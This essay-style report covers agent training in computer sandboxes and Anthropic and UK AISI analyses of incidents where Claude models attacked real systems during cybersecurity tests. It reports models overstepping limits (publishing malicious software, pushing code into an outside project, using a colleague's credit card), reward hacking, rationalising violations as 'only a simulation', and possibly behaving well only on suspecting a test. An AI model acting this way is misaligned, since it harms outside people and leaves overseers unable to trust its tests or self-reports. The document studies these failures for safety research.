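Showing the model example runs from WebShop, ALFWorld and a simulated laboratory before the trial-and-error training helped it keep the skills the examples covered, but made it more likely to lose others. With the examples, WebShop training reduced ALFWorld success by 22%, compared with 58% without them. In Sokoban, which the examples left out, success fell by 36% with the examples but rose by 2% without them.

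### Practice in a computer sandbox

A general-purpose environment can support a wider range of tasks. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a virtual computer for running commands, managing files and installing software. At first, a small model, Qwen3-4B, did worse on mathematics with the computer than without it. The model took about 24 turns per task and rarely used the computer's functions effectively.

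The researchers then trained the model in the sandbox on general reading tasks unrelated to mathematics. They stored the reading material in files, often among irrelevant ones, so the model had to look for what it needed.

| Mathematics score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| With the sandbox | 32.5 | 53.3 |
| Without the sandbox | 46.0 | 51.0 |

The number of turns fell to seven. The model also improved without the sandbox, which is more surprising because it had practised only with it. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to habits such as working in clear steps and checking results, because phrases indicating checking became almost twice as common in the model's answers. When they put the reading material in the prompt instead of in files, the mathematics score in the sandbox reached only 37.7, so having to explore probably mattered. A larger model that already used the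 computer well gained little in mathematics and got slightly worse at following instructions.

These results fit those of Xi and colleagues, because the training and test tasks differed but the computer stayed the same. They do not show how the model would behave on a computer where its actions had consequences. Cheng and colleagues' prompt correctly told the model that the sandbox was a safe, isolated place to explore freely, which encouraged the experimentation they wanted. An agent that has learned to explore freely needs to notice when its environment is no longer safe and isolated.

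### Four incidents on real systems

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests, where the model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional target. The testers told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connection open.

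The models described their surroundings in different ways.

| Model | Description of the real systems in its reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet |
| An internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise |

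Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that check new software. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and shown biased reasoning by discounting evidence that the internet was real.

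Only Mythos 5 and the research model claimed to be in a simulation. When the researchers questioned Opus 4.7 at different points in its run, it said the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission 75% of the time. Clearer signs that the company was real did not change its actions, but a notice denying permission reduced how often it engaged with the system from 69% to 23%. Opus 4.7 was mistaken about its authority, which a theory about simulations does not explain.

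### A learned bias towards "this is a simulation"

Anthropic hypothesizes that Mythos 5 made this mistake because many of the company's training environments are simulations, which may make its models lean towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. That conclusion is correct in training. A model with this bias would therefore do well on a test with more tasks of the same kind, and the test would not reveal the bias, as premise 4 of the argument predicts.

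A little probability shows how strong such a bias could be. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 training tasks were simulated and that the model starts from those odds. It then sees a sign that is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule,

odds that it is real = (1 / 999) × 100 ≈ 0.1

or a probability of about 9%. A model that started from even odds would reach 99%. But a second, independent sign of the same strength would bring the first model to 91%. Simulated training could thus explain why a model dismisses early signs of reality, but a model that weighed evidence properly would not keep dismissing them for long.

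The training records give some support to the hypothesis. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying that the environment was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in certain tasks that involved using websites and applications. Some of these tasks had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. In one episode, the model bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. The model was right about the sandbox, but the training gave it practice in using an excuse that would be dangerous elsewhere.

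Anthropic also built simulated versions of the security tests, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In about three quarters of these, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it described the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. It never did severe harm after stating that both the infrastructure and the people were real. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did severe harm in 31% and 33% of runs, and only when they stated that the environment was a simulation.

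This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. The environments were simulated, so a model could have correctly inferred this from flaws it noticed. The stated belief may also be an excuse that the model produces after it has chosen what to do. To find out whether the belief causes the behaviour, researchers have to change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### Why simulated training is not the whole explanation

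Anthropic returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, edited the preceding text to make the internet look more real, and let the model continue. The share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

Adding a line stating that the host was on the public internet worked better. Mythos 5 then never continued by the original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated alternative. The model's belief about whether its target is real therefore has some influence, but it seems to have needed proof that the target was real before it would stop, when reasonable doubt that it was simulated should have been enough.

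A fixed assumption learned in training also fails to explain why the same model judged the same evidence differently out of context. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident on its own, they classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly interpreted only about 1% that way. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original model only sometimes raised the issue. Still, the copies had the same training as the original, so something in the situation must have added to any general bias.

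Mythos 5's own recent actions were probably one reason it returned to its plan. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time right after reading the reminder, but only 40% of the time after three more turns.

Another factor is pressure to finish a task that has become impossible. After the test environment shut down its proper target, the research model spent a long time investigating whether the internet was real, reached the wrong conclusion, and looked for its target elsewhere. When Anthropic replayed the run with an explicit option to give up without penalty, the model always gave up within four turns of losing the target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to abandon its task, but the command for doing so did not work.

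The training records do not show a single cause either. Anthropic searched for a broader kind of biased reasoning, in which a model recognises a rule and then justifies violating it. This reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% near the end. If training had consistently rewarded the habit, the share should have risen. Only 0.5% of the flagged episodes argued that the environment wasn't real, while 42.1% argued that the tests would not check for the violation.

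The simulation excuse also became less common during Mythos 5's training, falling from 0.65% to 0.14% in the families of tasks where it occurred. Opus 5 had a higher rate late in its own training (0.21%), yet it behaved better than Mythos 5 in the simulated security tests. The frequency of the excuse in training is thus a poor predictor of later harmful behaviour. The hypothesis could still be true, since a model could learn from all its simulated tasks to expect simulations, including from those where it behaved well.

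In a related set of tests, a model could finish its task only by overstepping the limits of its environment. Anthropic suspects that much of the difference between its models in these tests comes from reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In a separate experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to reward hack and tested it in a simplified recreation of another company's security incident. This version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary models did so, including Mythos 5, so the experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to attacks but not that it caused the original incident.

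### Training on tasks that cannot be completed

Simulated training does not seem to be the problem in itself, because more of it helped when Anthropic changed what the simulations rewarded. Anthropic made ordinary tasks impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It calls these and similar exercises alignment environments.

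The researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 saved halfway through its training and trained it further on a more varied set of alignment environments. They then compared the result with the finished Mythos 5 in 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning. Another model graded the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

| Version | Mean score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Halfway through training | about 5.2 |
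| Finished Mythos 5 | about 4.1 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | about 2.8 |

Both later versions had the same starting point, so this comparison is better evidence about the effect of training than one between separate models. The result also fits the account of missing support, because an agent that has practised only solvable tasks has little experience of stopping when it should, and the new environments provide that experience. But the scenarios were also simulated, so the scores do not establish how the model would behave on a real system.

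Anthropic had early versions of a few such environments when it trained Mythos 5. It left them out of the final version because it was unsure of their quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now calls the omission a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

### Improvement or recognition of the test

A separate incident led to a dispute about whether newer models had improved. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested Mythos 5 and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected with the test. AISI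 (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

Anthropic and AISI both published analyses on 23 October. They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in their comparisons and that newer Claude models attacked much less often. They disagreed about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised they were being tested.

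*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's full report (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), gives reasons for that doubt. When the researchers read the reasoning of Opus 5.5, a newer Claude model, they found more remarks that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Such remarks generally preceded a decision not to attack. A model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well, whereas one that believes it is in a simulation may see no reason to stop, because it thinks the victims are fake.

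A model that suspects it is being tested can appear safer than it is. Suppose that an old model attacks in 80% of runs and never suspects an alignment test. A new model suspects a test in 60% of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks at the same 80% rate in the rest. Its overall attack rate would be 0.4 × 80% = 32%, which looks like a large improvement even though the model is just as likely to attack when it sees no sign of a test. Researchers could compare only the runs without such suspicions, but a model does not always write down what affects its decision.

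Anthropic's comparison of two versions of Mythos 5 is evidence that alignment training helps, but it does not show how much of the improvement in later models came from recognising tests. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less likely than Mythos 5 to do severe harm even when they concluded that the environment was fake. This makes it less likely that the improvement came only from changes in how often the models identified a simulation. However, it does not show whether the models behaved better because they had better values or because they suspected that the simulation was there to judge them.

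Järviniemi and colleagues also found that models' actions did not always match their answers. They edited the summary that Mythos 5 used to keep track of its work, adding as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. Adding a further section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models compared, including two from OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. An operator who questions an agent may therefore learn little about how it will act in the middle of a long task.

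In Mythos 5's reasoning, the researchers also found clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated, but no clearly invalid ones that the maintainer was real. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers use. A learned bias towards believing that situations are simulated would produce this pattern, but so would reasoning that favoured any conclusion allowing the model to continue.

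AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in entirely simulated tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions more often than two of its predecessors, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the later investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They still advise evaluators to count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that its environment is simulated, as Mythos 5 did about the real internet.
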